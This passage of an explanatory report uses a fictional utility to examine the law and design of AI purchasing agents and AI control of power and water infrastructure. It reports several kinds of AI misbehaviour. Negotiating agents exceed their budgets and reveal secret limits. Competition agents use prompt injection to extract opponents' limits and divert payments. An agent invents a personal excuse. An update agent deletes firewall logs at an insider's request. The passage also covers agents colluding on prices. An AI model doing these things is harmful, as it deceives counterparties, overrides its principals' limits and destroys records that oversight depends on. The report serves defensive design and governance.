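In a later article, Desai and Riedl (2026) suggest that software design can address some of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point to client-server systems, in which one program makes a request and another decides whether to carry it out. Ardwell could use this design to stop its negotiator from sending an order it was not allowed to place, whereas the law can usually only punish a human buyer afterwards.

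DeMott has the stronger argument about legal status. Treating software as a legal agent would give Ardwell's suppliers no claim beyond those they already have against Ardwell, because the software cannot owe duties or pay damages. Courts could still use agency law's rules on authority and knowledge as guides to what is fair between two businesses, provided they explain why each rule fits software and don't rely on the word "agent".

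### The €4.8 million parts

Suppose Ardwell's negotiator agrees to pay €4.8 million for switchgear parts worth €480,000. The contract is governed by the law of an imaginary country that has enacted the whole Model Law, including Article 8, and the parties have not agreed otherwise.

Articles 5 and 7 apply whatever the seller knew. Under Article 5, the contract does not fail just because nobody at Ardwell reviewed it. Under Article 7, the offer to pay €4.8 million is Ardwell's act, because Ardwell was using the system to buy parts. Ardwell therefore owes the seller €4.32 million more than the parts are worth, unless it can rely on Article 8 or another rule.

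**The seller had reason to know the offer was a mistake.** The seller had quoted €480,000 that morning, and the negotiator replied by offering ten times as much. The seller's sales manager saw the offer and accepted it within a minute.

Ardwell must first show that it could not reasonably have expected the offer. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that Ardwell's staff were surprised. A court would consider the type of transaction, usual trade practice and what Ardwell could have learned about its system. Ardwell would have a strong case if the negotiator had handled thousands of similar orders correctly. But if it had misplaced a decimal point twice in testing and Ardwell had released it anyway, the seller could argue that Ardwell should have expected such an error. If that argument succeeded, Article 8 would not protect Ardwell, even though the seller knew the price was wrong.

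The second condition is easier to meet. No buyer knowingly offers ten times the price it has just been quoted, so the seller should have known that Ardwell did not expect its system to make such an offer. If Ardwell meets both conditions, the seller cannot rely on the offer or claim the €4.8 million.

Ardwell does not automatically get the parts for €480,000, because Article 8 stops the seller from relying on the unexpected action but doesn't set a corrected price. If the offer was the only basis for the deal, there is probably no contract, and Ardwell must arrange a new purchase. If the parties had already agreed on €480,000 and the negotiator later "amended" the price, the original contract should survive.

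**The seller had no reason to know.** This time the seller had not quoted a price. A storm had damaged networks across the region, and other companies had been paying many times the normal price for immediate delivery. The negotiator had misread the date of a routine repair, so its messages stressed urgency, and Ardwell looked to the seller like another desperate buyer.

Ardwell may still satisfy the first condition, but it fails the second, so Article 8 does not apply. Ardwell must pay €4.8 million unless its contract or another rule of law releases it. The law of mistake is unlikely to help, because in many countries it also depends on what the other party knew. An American court could consider whether enforcement would be unconscionable, but it may have little sympathy for an electricity company that chose to buy without human review. Ardwell might have a claim against the negotiator's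 developer, which a later section covers.

This result seems right because Ardwell chose and used the system and could have limited what it offered, whereas the seller had no way of discovering the error. If Ardwell could cancel, every supplier would have to check whether the business using an AI buyer intended each offer.

The case is hardest if the seller also used an AI system, and that system accepted the offer at 2 a.m. with the €480,000 quotation on file. No one at the seller knew about it at the time. On the *Quoine* majority's approach, Ardwell would probably have to pay. Article 8 is more favourable to Ardwell because, under the guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the seller's situation would have known. If that situation includes the quotation in the seller's own records, Ardwell should win, but a court might limit it to what the staff could see. Article 8 also doesn't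 specify when the seller must have known, so it is unclear whether it matters that an employee noticed the price at 9 a.m., before sending the parts.

Ardwell may also struggle to prove its case. Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof, and according to the guide, AI systems' actions can be hard to explain or trace. A record of the negotiator's instructions, tests and messages would be Ardwell's best evidence that the offer was unusual for the negotiator.

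### Writing the answer into the contract

Ardwell can agree on similar rules with its suppliers without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, is preparing model terms for this with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the latest text, a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the ELI's governing bodies have not yet approved.

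The terms are meant for a framework contract covering many future deals, or for the rules of an online marketplace. The parties agree which AI systems they may use and promise not to challenge a deal solely because no person supervised it. They can name the permitted systems or describe what a permitted system must be able to do. Naming them is simple, but a supplier's update could leave Ardwell using a system that is no longer on the list. Under one option in the draft, Ardwell would then have to compensate the other side for any resulting losses and might lose the right to escape an unexpected outcome.

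The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice between them matters. Suppose Ardwell's framework contract allows the parties' systems to make purchases of up to €5 million, and Ardwell has set its own negotiator to pay at most 10% above the list price. The negotiator then agrees to pay €4.8 million for the €480,000 parts.

| Definition | What makes an outcome unexpected | The €4.8 million purchase |
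|---|---|---|
| A | It falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Not unexpected, because it is below €5 million |
| B | The parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the system and its purposes | Probably unexpected, because the price is ten times the normal one |
| C | It departs from the settings or objectives that the user chose in accordance with the contract | Unexpected, because it breaks Ardwell's 10% limit |

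Definition A is the easiest to check, since both parties can read the contract, but it depends on how well they write the limits. Definition B is flexible but more likely to lead to a dispute. Definition C suits Ardwell in this example but would worry a careful supplier, because the supplier cannot see Ardwell's settings and might suspect Ardwell of inventing one afterwards. The supplier should insist on a reliable record of the settings at the time of the deal.

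Ardwell must then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Every option first makes each party responsible for its own system's actions. Option A then releases the party automatically. Option B, which has its own test of reasonableness, lets the party object promptly, but both sides must agree to release it. That isn't much protection, because a supplier with a €4.32 million windfall has little reason to agree. Option C lets the party reject or accept the outcome, with prompt notice either way. Option D lets the party reject it only by giving prompt notice, so a party that stays silent or waits too long must honour the deal.

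Except for Option B, these terms could protect Ardwell far more than Article 8 would. Article 8 helps only if the seller knew or should have known of the problem. Options A, C and D have no such condition, so Ardwell could walk away from the contract even if the seller was innocent and had already started making the parts. The draft is meant to reflect the substance of the Model Law, but on this point it moves a large risk from the user of the system to the other party. A supplier should ask for that condition to be added, or at least for payment of its costs.

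For a company like Ardwell, which will sometimes face errors made by the other party, definition A with option D is probably the best starting point. Both parties can see the limits, and a short deadline stops either of them from waiting to see which way prices move. The limits need to be much tighter than €5 million for this to work. The terms also bind only the parties, and they cannot validate a contract that is invalid under the governing law.

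Ardwell should not copy these terms unchanged into its contracts with households. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner accept that consumer contracts would need different wording, partly because of the rules against unfair terms. The ELI adopted separate model rules in 2025 for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. These are also proposals for legislators and have no force by themselves. They are broader than UNCITRAL's Model Law because they cover the consumer's contract for the assistant as well as the contracts the assistant makes. If a customer's assistant switched them to an Ardwell tariff that cost twice as much, the rules would be relevant to the customer's dealings with both Ardwell and the assistant's supplier.

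EU legislators may soon have a chance to consider such questions. The European Commission presented its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

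## Setting limits on what an AI negotiator may agree

Ardwell will usually have to honour whatever its contract system agrees, so it needs to decide in advance what the system may agree to. Researchers have tested AI negotiators in simulations and in one small market with real goods. Developers have since released newer models, so Ardwell should not use the error rates from these tests to predict how a system bought in December 2026 would perform. The same mistakes are still worth testing for, especially if a supplier runs its product on a small model to save money.

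### Going over budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave one AI agent a budget and told it to buy a product from another agent as cheaply as possible. The products were cars, electronics and houses with real retail prices. Nine models played both buyer and seller. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost. With the lowest budgets, no acceptable deal existed, and the buyer should have walked away.

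Depending on the model, AI buyers went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases. Every overrun happened when the budget was below the retail price. Even the best negotiator overall, OpenAI's o3, went over budget 2.73% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had the lowest rate.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. The researchers had told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller. Part of that gap exists because a buyer that obeys a low budget can only close a deal at a low price.

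### Losing to a better negotiator

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best field trial so far, because people handed over real belongings. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell for them without anyone approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

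The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger model. Anthropic was also testing its own products on its own staff, and it charges more for the stronger model. But Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with other companies' models. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weaker buying agents paid 1% to 2% more and weaker selling agents took in 7% to 14% less.

Small losses add up in procurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an August 2026 paper, notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with individually, so systematic errors spread across many transactions. If Ardwell places 5,000 orders a year averaging €2,000 and overpays by 2%, it loses €200,000, or an average of €40 per order. No price ceiling would catch such small overpayments, so Ardwell should have human buyers negotiate a random sample of orders and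 compare the prices.

### Manipulation by the other side

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their instructions. The agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations.

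The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, which means putting commands in its messages that the other side's model treats as instructions. This made its opponents reveal what they would accept. The agent's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large businesses. Other agents rated this agent among the worst to deal with, which lowered its overall ranking. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length, working out its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, and had safeguards to keep that analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations.

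Friendly agents closed more deals but got less from each one than dominant agents did. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) suggests that the best mix of friendliness and dominance depends on the type of negotiation. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Ardwell would probably gain more from good preparation and secrecy than from adjusting its negotiator's tone.

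*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some sellers used fake awards or reviews, scare stories about rivals, or prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics.

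Even the models that resisted manipulation tended to take the first offer they received. Across the models, agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time, which is harmless if all the offers are equally good. Agents also chose worse when they had more sellers to consider. Going from three search results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Ardwell can reduce the risk of accepting a poor first offer by having ordinary software collect at least three quotes and pass them to the negotiator together.

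### Granting authority

Ardwell should write down the negotiator's authority as it would for a new buyer, but with fewer gaps, because the negotiator may not notice that an order is odd. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants clear limits on AI agents that serve consumers. Ardwell might authorise purchases of spare parts as follows.

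| Limit | Ardwell's rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replacement switchgear parts for two named substations | Buying things because they are cheap |
| Price ceiling | €50,000 an order and €200,000 a month, including delivery and tax | Splitting a large purchase into small orders |
| Forbidden terms | No advance payment, automatic renewal or exclusivity | A low price that hides a bad contract |
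| Counterparties | 12 suppliers whose identity and bank details Ardwell has checked | Paying a fake supplier |
| Expiry | 31 January, or when the parts are bought | Buying after the need has passed |
| Human approval | Orders above €20,000, prices more than 10% above the last one paid, and any change to standard terms | Large or unusual commitments that nobody has considered |

A person must approve the deal before the negotiator accepts it, because the supplier may be able to enforce it afterwards. Ardwell should use past orders to set the threshold. If it places 400 orders a month and 5% of them exceed €20,000, a €20,000 threshold would give a buyer about one order to check each working day. With a €1,000 threshold, the buyer might have 300 orders a month to check and would only glance at many of them.

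Ardwell should also consider hiding the €50,000 ceiling from the negotiator by keeping it in separate software and giving the negotiator only a target of €18,000. The negotiator then could not reveal the ceiling and would have less reason to settle early. However, it would sometimes refer or abandon a deal that Ardwell would have accepted.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A language model processes the instruction "Never spend more than €50,000" only as text, alongside everything else it reads, including the supplier's messages. Zhu and colleagues told their AI buyers to reject any offer above budget, but some accepted such offers anyway. Ardwell can enforce the limit by giving the negotiator a payment card capped at €50,000. The card company then declines any larger payment, whatever the supplier has persuaded the negotiator to do.

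A payment limit may still act too late. At an online checkout, a declined card usually ends the purchase, but many suppliers send an invoice and allow 30 days to pay. The negotiator could accept a €480,000 order today, and the payment system would not block the payment until next month, when Ardwell might already owe the money.

Ardwell therefore needs a check on orders as well as payments, using the client-server design described earlier. The negotiator fills in a standard order form, and a program compares the supplier, total price, terms and date with the written authority before sending the order. The negotiator might still type "we accept" in an email, so Ardwell's framework contracts should state that only orders sent through the program are binding. The standard form also helps the program catch forbidden terms, which software can easily miss in a supplier's own wording.

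### What a signed mandate proves

A business may also need to prove to outsiders what it authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" for this. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Ardwell signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the text. If someone altered €9,000 to €90,000, the check would fail.

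In AP2's original design, a purchase made while no person is present works roughly like this:

1. An Ardwell buyer signs an "intent mandate" allowing the negotiator to buy up to 12 relays for at most €9,000 by Friday evening.
2. A seller offers specific relays at a specific price and signs the offer.
3. If the offer meets the conditions, the negotiator produces a "cart mandate" for that exact purchase.
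4. The payment companies receive a further mandate showing that an AI agent was involved, and decide whether to approve the payment.

If a person is present, they see the final purchase and sign for it themselves. AP2 is mainly for shopping, but Ardwell could sign the authority for its supply orders in the same way.

Suppose the negotiator pays €12,000. The intent mandate is strong evidence that Ardwell authorised at most €9,000, and a seller who had seen it could hardly claim to have believed otherwise. But if the negotiator pays €8,900 for relays that other sellers offer at €6,000, the mandate helps the seller, because the purchase was within the limit.

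A signature also cannot show who used the key. If a thief signs with Ardwell's key, the mandate will look genuine. The signature does not show whether the seller told the truth or delivered the relays, so Ardwell should keep the negotiation messages and delivery records too. The conditions must be precise, because neither software nor a judge can easily check whether a purchase met a condition like "good relays at a fair price".

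The organisations promoting or criticising these systems have their own interests. Google and the payment companies gain if agents buy more. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology could outpace consumer protections and industry standards. Banks have good reason to worry because they often have to refund fraud victims, but they also benefit from standards that keep payments within their own systems.

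The American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside court, has proposed a Legal Context Protocol. It charges fees for its cases, so it could earn more if contracts made by AI agents send disputes to arbitration. Before adopting any protocol that adds legal terms to a deal, Ardwell should check which country's law and which court or arbitrator those terms specify. Otherwise, its AI negotiator could accept them on thousands of orders.

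### False statements during a negotiation

In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. This invention was harmless, but Ardwell's negotiator could just as easily tell a supplier, falsely, that a rival had offered the same parts for €400,000.

If no rival had made that offer and the supplier cut its price because of the statement, the supplier might be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. Under the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967, Ardwell would generally be liable for the supplier's loss unless it proved that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. That would be very difficult if the negotiator had made up the offer and no employee had seen the message.

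Ardwell should let the negotiator mention rival offers, deadlines or stock levels only when it can retrieve them from a company record, and should have software check those statements before they go out. The negotiator should also be able to keep secrets without lying, for example by declining to answer when a supplier asks for Ardwell's maximum price.

Consumer law applies when Ardwell's software deals with UK households. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces that law. The central rule of its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026, revised October 2026) is that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

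In the March version, the CMA said businesses should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. It also told businesses to test an agent before using it, monitor it and fix problems quickly. It asked for a "human in the loop", but its examples describe an experienced person regularly reviewing the agent's conversations, which is less demanding than approving every message. Ardwell should check these steps against the October revision.

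When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer rules apply to AI agents as to any other product. An AI sales agent that falsely tells a household a tariff offer ends tonight would be misleading the customer, just as a human salesperson would.

### When sellers' systems coordinate prices

The CMA's consumer guidance does not cover price coordination between competitors, which falls under the Competition Act 1998. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA's established position is that the ban on cartels applies to algorithms that businesses operate. The legal risk depends on how the coordination happens. Suppose three transformer suppliers sell to Ardwell through AI agents:

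- **The agents contact each other.** If they exchange planned prices and the suppliers then charge similar amounts, the suppliers may have broken the law, even if no employee told the agents to do it.
- **The suppliers share a pricing service.** If it uses each supplier's confidential data to advise the others, it could act as the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to each other.
- **The agents learn separately.** If each one discovers that price cuts provoke retaliation and stops making them, there may be no agreement to punish, as in the securities-trading simulation described earlier.

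The CMA is paying more attention to these risks. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the CMA's concern about "agentic collusion", in which several businesses' agents set prices in ways that weaken competition. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the CMA has signalled it is expanding its ability to enforce the law in this area.

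When Ardwell sells, it should block its agent from contacting competitors and ask any pricing supplier whether it pools clients' data. When Ardwell buys, it is more likely to be the victim, but its negotiator could carry information between suppliers. Buyers often quote one supplier's price to another to get a better deal, which is usually lawful. This practice becomes dangerous if a supplier tells Ardwell's negotiator its future prices, expecting them to reach a rival, and the rival uses them to set its own. The negotiator should therefore pass on only current quotes for Ardwell's own orders, and never a supplier's plans for other customers.

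## Letting an AI system run critical infrastructure

If Ardwell's contract system buys the wrong parts, Ardwell can argue about the money afterwards, but a mistake by its grid system could damage equipment or injure someone within seconds. The grid system works through operational technology, the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Engineers built layers of protection into this technology long before anyone connected AI to it, so the danger depends largely on which layers the AI can reach.

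### From sensor to safety trip

A water treatment plant adds chlorine to kill germs. A sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water, and a small industrial computer, the controller, compares the reading with a target called the set point. If the set point is 1.0 milligrams per litre and the sensor reads 0.8, the controller speeds up the pump that injects the chlorine. It then takes another reading and adjusts the pump again. Engineers call this a control loop, and a large plant may have hundreds.

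Control-room operators supervise the loops on screens that show readings and alarms. They mostly change set points, and the controllers move the equipment.

Safety equipment is separate from the controller. It has its own sensors and logic and does one simple job, such as stopping the chlorine pump if the level passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. This is called a trip. On an electricity network, protective relays open circuit breakers when the current is too high, usually in a fraction of a second. Because the equipment is separate, a faulty controller cannot disable it. But a trip does not prevent bad decisions that stay within its limit.

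### Where AI can sit

AI has the least direct control over equipment when it only makes forecasts. It might predict tomorrow's electricity demand, which people or other software then use to decide which power stations to run. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on this kind of forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

The next step is using AI for advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to help decide which equipment to maintain first. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) how real-time recommendations could help its operators make faster decisions at critical moments.

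AI can also change the set points itself, as it has in Google's data centres. In 2016 an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff checked and applied them. Staff found that the recommendations worked but took too much effort to apply, so by 2018 Google was letting the system apply them. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the local control system, which checked it against separate limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

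In the most direct form of control, AI replaces the controller and operates the equipment itself. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced staff had been operating by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the process. The plant adopted the system permanently in 2023.

These companies were reporting on their own technology, and both sites had an advantage that Ardwell lacks. A chemical plant can usually stop production if its controls fail, and a data centre can move some work elsewhere. An electricity network has to keep running, because a shutdown is one of the main harms its operators are trying to prevent. Ardwell's grid system changes set points without human approval, so it is an autonomous AI system even though ordinary controllers still move the equipment.

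### Why operators want it

Grid operators have less time and more to watch than they used to. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, has found that new risks are reducing the margin for error (American Public Power Association, 2026). Data centres are one reason. In an alert about large computing loads, NERC (2026) described sudden drops in demand and power oscillations that happen within seconds and leave little or no time to respond. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

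Automatic control is safer than manual control when a person cannot react in time. Nobody can notice a short circuit and open a breaker within a tenth of a second. People can also fail in slower emergencies. In August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and for more than an hour the operators did not understand that their network was in trouble. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. Investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented it. An automatic scheme that disconnected customers when the voltage fell might have done this in time.

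However, this argument supports automation in general, not necessarily AI. Relays and emergency disconnection schemes follow fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly. AI is more useful when no one can write a good rule, such as when a network must coordinate thousands of home batteries and solar panels. Ardwell should therefore use AI to find cheaper ways of running the network within safe limits, and leave emergencies to simpler equipment.

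### The December 2025 guidance

The most detailed advice on using AI to run critical infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its four principles create no legal duties.

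The first is to understand AI, including how it fails and how developers should build it securely. The agencies want staff to learn enough to question its output. They suggest checking that output against other instruments, or against what a person can see and feel at the machine.

The second is to consider whether AI belongs in the plant. Owners should first ask whether established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should find out where their data goes and make suppliers disclose any AI inside their products. They should also be able to switch AI features off, because a replacement controller might come with a model that Ardwell did not request.

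Third, owners should set up governance and assurance. Senior leaders, engineers and cybersecurity staff need defined responsibilities. Owners should test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic hardware that is not running the plant, and only then on the live system.

The fourth principle is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely, which includes knowing how often the AI will be wrong. Suppose Ardwell has 1,000 transformers and five are about to fail. A model that catches four of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will produce about 24 alarms, of which 20 are false. Staff who check 20 healthy transformers to find four failing ones may start ignoring the alarms, even though the model classifies about 98% of the transformers correctly.

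### Keeping AI away from safety functions

CISA and its partner agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can make up plausible facts and give different answers to the same input. The agencies are less strict about other kinds of machine learning, and note that some modern controllers already run small trained models for jobs such as detecting anomalies. But they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

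They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This suits forecasting and advice, but a system that changes set points needs some way in, which Ardwell should make as narrow as possible. A small gateway program could accept only a few named set points, reject any value outside a fixed range, and limit how quickly values change. The gateway should have no connection to the protective relays, because attackers could use it to reach them. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant through its network. Independent relays may also help keep the grid system outside the AI Act's definition of a safety component.

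The advice to keep a human in the loop is harder to follow. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A system that changes set points every five minutes makes up to 288 rounds of changes a day, too many for an operator to check properly. It would be better for the gateway to enforce the limits and for an operator to decide only on the AI's requests to exceed them.

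### Manual fallback

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before the process switches back, and include the procedure in their emergency plans.

Conventional automation is usually a better first fallback than manual control, because a control room may have too few people to run hundreds of loops by hand. Ardwell could keep its old control program running in the background. If the AI missed three updates in a row or repeatedly tried to set forbidden values, the old program would take over with conservative set points and alert an operator. Operators would take manual control only as a last resort.

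Switching from the AI back to the old program can itself be dangerous. If the AI has been running several lines close to their limits, returning at once to the old set points could move a large amount of power onto a line that is already full. The old program should therefore start from the current state of the network and change it gradually.

A fallback also depends on people who remember how to use it. The agencies warn that operators may lose their manual skills if they rely on AI, and Utility Dive reports that a New York audit of utilities' AI use identified a risk in "growing dependency". Ardwell could run one shift a month without the AI. This would reduce the expected savings but show whether the fallback works. If Ardwell has cut its control-room staff because the AI works so well, the exercise may show that it no longer has enough people to operate without it.

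### Drift

A model can become less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data, a problem engineers call drift. If Ardwell's developer trained the grid system before thousands of customers bought heat pumps, the system may underestimate demand on cold evenings, even though no one has changed or attacked the software.

Drift is fairly easy to detect in a forecast. If demand forecasts were off by 2% on average at launch, Ardwell might investigate when the average error reaches 4% and switch to the fallback at 6%. Drift is harder to detect in decisions, because nobody can see what would have happened with a different set point. Ardwell can check whether the system's inputs still resemble its training data, and compare the system's choices with those of a conventional program in a simulation. The agencies also advise setting safe operating bounds that would reveal drift, and testing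 updated models in simulation before using them.

### What an AI agent may touch

In May 2026, six agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published further guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It is also advisory and deals mainly with AI agents built on large language models. The agencies recommend using these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An owner following this advice could let an agent draft maintenance reports but not run the grid.

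Their more specific advice is useful for any system that can act:

- **Identity.** Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and keys, and the network should refuse any agent that is not on a trusted register. If three agents share one password, Ardwell cannot tell which of them opened a breaker.
- **Permissions.** An agent should have only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. It should not be able to increase its own permissions or alter the logs of what it did.
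- **Approval.** A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. The designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that makes this decision could simply classify a dangerous action as routine.

The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and deletes records that investigators may need. It could not have deleted the logs if it had been able to write only to the folders that updates use.

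Many small actions that need no approval can add up to a large one. An agent that may change the voltage target by 1% without approval could do so ten times in an hour. Ardwell should limit the total change over a period as well as the size of each step, as it does by capping its negotiator's monthly spending.

### Binding rules for the North American grid

Governments have also made binding rules for infrastructure, but wrote most of them without AI in mind. In the US, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They would not cover most of Ardwell's local network.

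NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified human operators in the posts that control the high-voltage grid in real time, and its *Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic training programme for them. A company therefore cannot leave those posts empty and let AI do the work. But the certification standard concerns who fills the post, so a certified operator could sit beside an AI system that makes almost every decision.

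NERC's cybersecurity standards cover, among other things, who can access important control systems and how companies manage changes to them. A February 2026 post on Energy Central points out that they contain no rules for or against AI. The standards could still stop an engineer from installing an unapproved model, but an approved model can make poor decisions.

NERC comes closest to testing decisions in its standard on automatic schemes that protect the grid, for example by disconnecting a power station when a major line fails. The standard, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), is meant to ensure that these schemes do not create unacceptable risks of their own. It requires owners to submit new or functionally modified schemes for review. According to FERC's summary of the standard, the regional reliability coordinator must complete that review before a scheme is used, and planners must re-evaluate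 each scheme at least every five years.

This would be a good template for AI, but it doesn't fit well. NERC's definition covers schemes that respond to predetermined conditions, while a learning system may respond to patterns that nobody specified. Five years is also far too long between evaluations of a model that its supplier retrains every few months.

The grid industry already accepts that it must check some models against reality. In February 2026, FERC approved new standards on the data and models that companies use to plan and operate the grid (Federal Register, 2026). These are mostly engineering models of how power stations and lines behave, not AI systems that choose actions. Regulators could extend this check to AI by requiring companies to compare what a system predicted with what happened after it acted.

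### Security and resilience rules in the EU

The EU has two main directives on infrastructure, which member states put into effect through national law. NIS2 covers cybersecurity and generally applies to medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water. These companies must manage risks to their computer systems with measures that include access controls, supplier checks, backups and plans for continuing to operate. A company's management must approve and oversee these measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. The UK has similar but older security regulations for operators of essential services.

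The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other threats, such as floods, accidents and sabotage. It applies to designated critical entities, which governments had until July 2026 to identify. A designated company has nine months from notification to assess its risks, so if Ardwell received its notice in August 2026, its assessment is due in about May 2027. The company must also take measures to prevent disruption, limit the damage and restore the service.

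Neither directive fits an AI system's accidental errors well. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services that computer systems provide, which could include a blackout that an AI system caused by accident. The definition less clearly covers a system that keeps the service running but runs it badly. The resilience directive leaves cybersecurity matters to NIS2 and is mainly about keeping essential services available. Both would give Ardwell good reasons to maintain a manual fallback, but neither specifically requires it to show that the AI chooses sensible set points.

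The AI Act will cover accuracy and testing more directly once its high-risk duties apply.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

In April 2025, Montana's governor signed a bill that specifically addresses AI control of infrastructure, though it requires much less than some descriptions suggest. The enacted text does not require shutdowns, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

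An amended draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) strikes out several duties that an earlier version would have placed on the deployer. The deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and test a fallback plan and review it every year.

In their place, section 4 of the Act as passed by the Montana Legislature requires a "reasonable" risk management policy. The deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but need not follow it. The Act also names "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The deployer develops the policy after deploying the system,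 and the Act sets no deadline for finishing it and no penalty for failing to do so.

The duty's scope is also unclear. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same phrase for decisions about individuals, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, a system that sets water pressure might fall outside the law. A court could reasonably reject that reading, because it would leave a section about infrastructure with very little effect.

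Most of the Act protects the use of computers by requiring government restrictions to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The earlier draft listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest, but the final Act lists only ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a shutdown requirement, though doing so would be harder.

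### A wrong set point at a water plant

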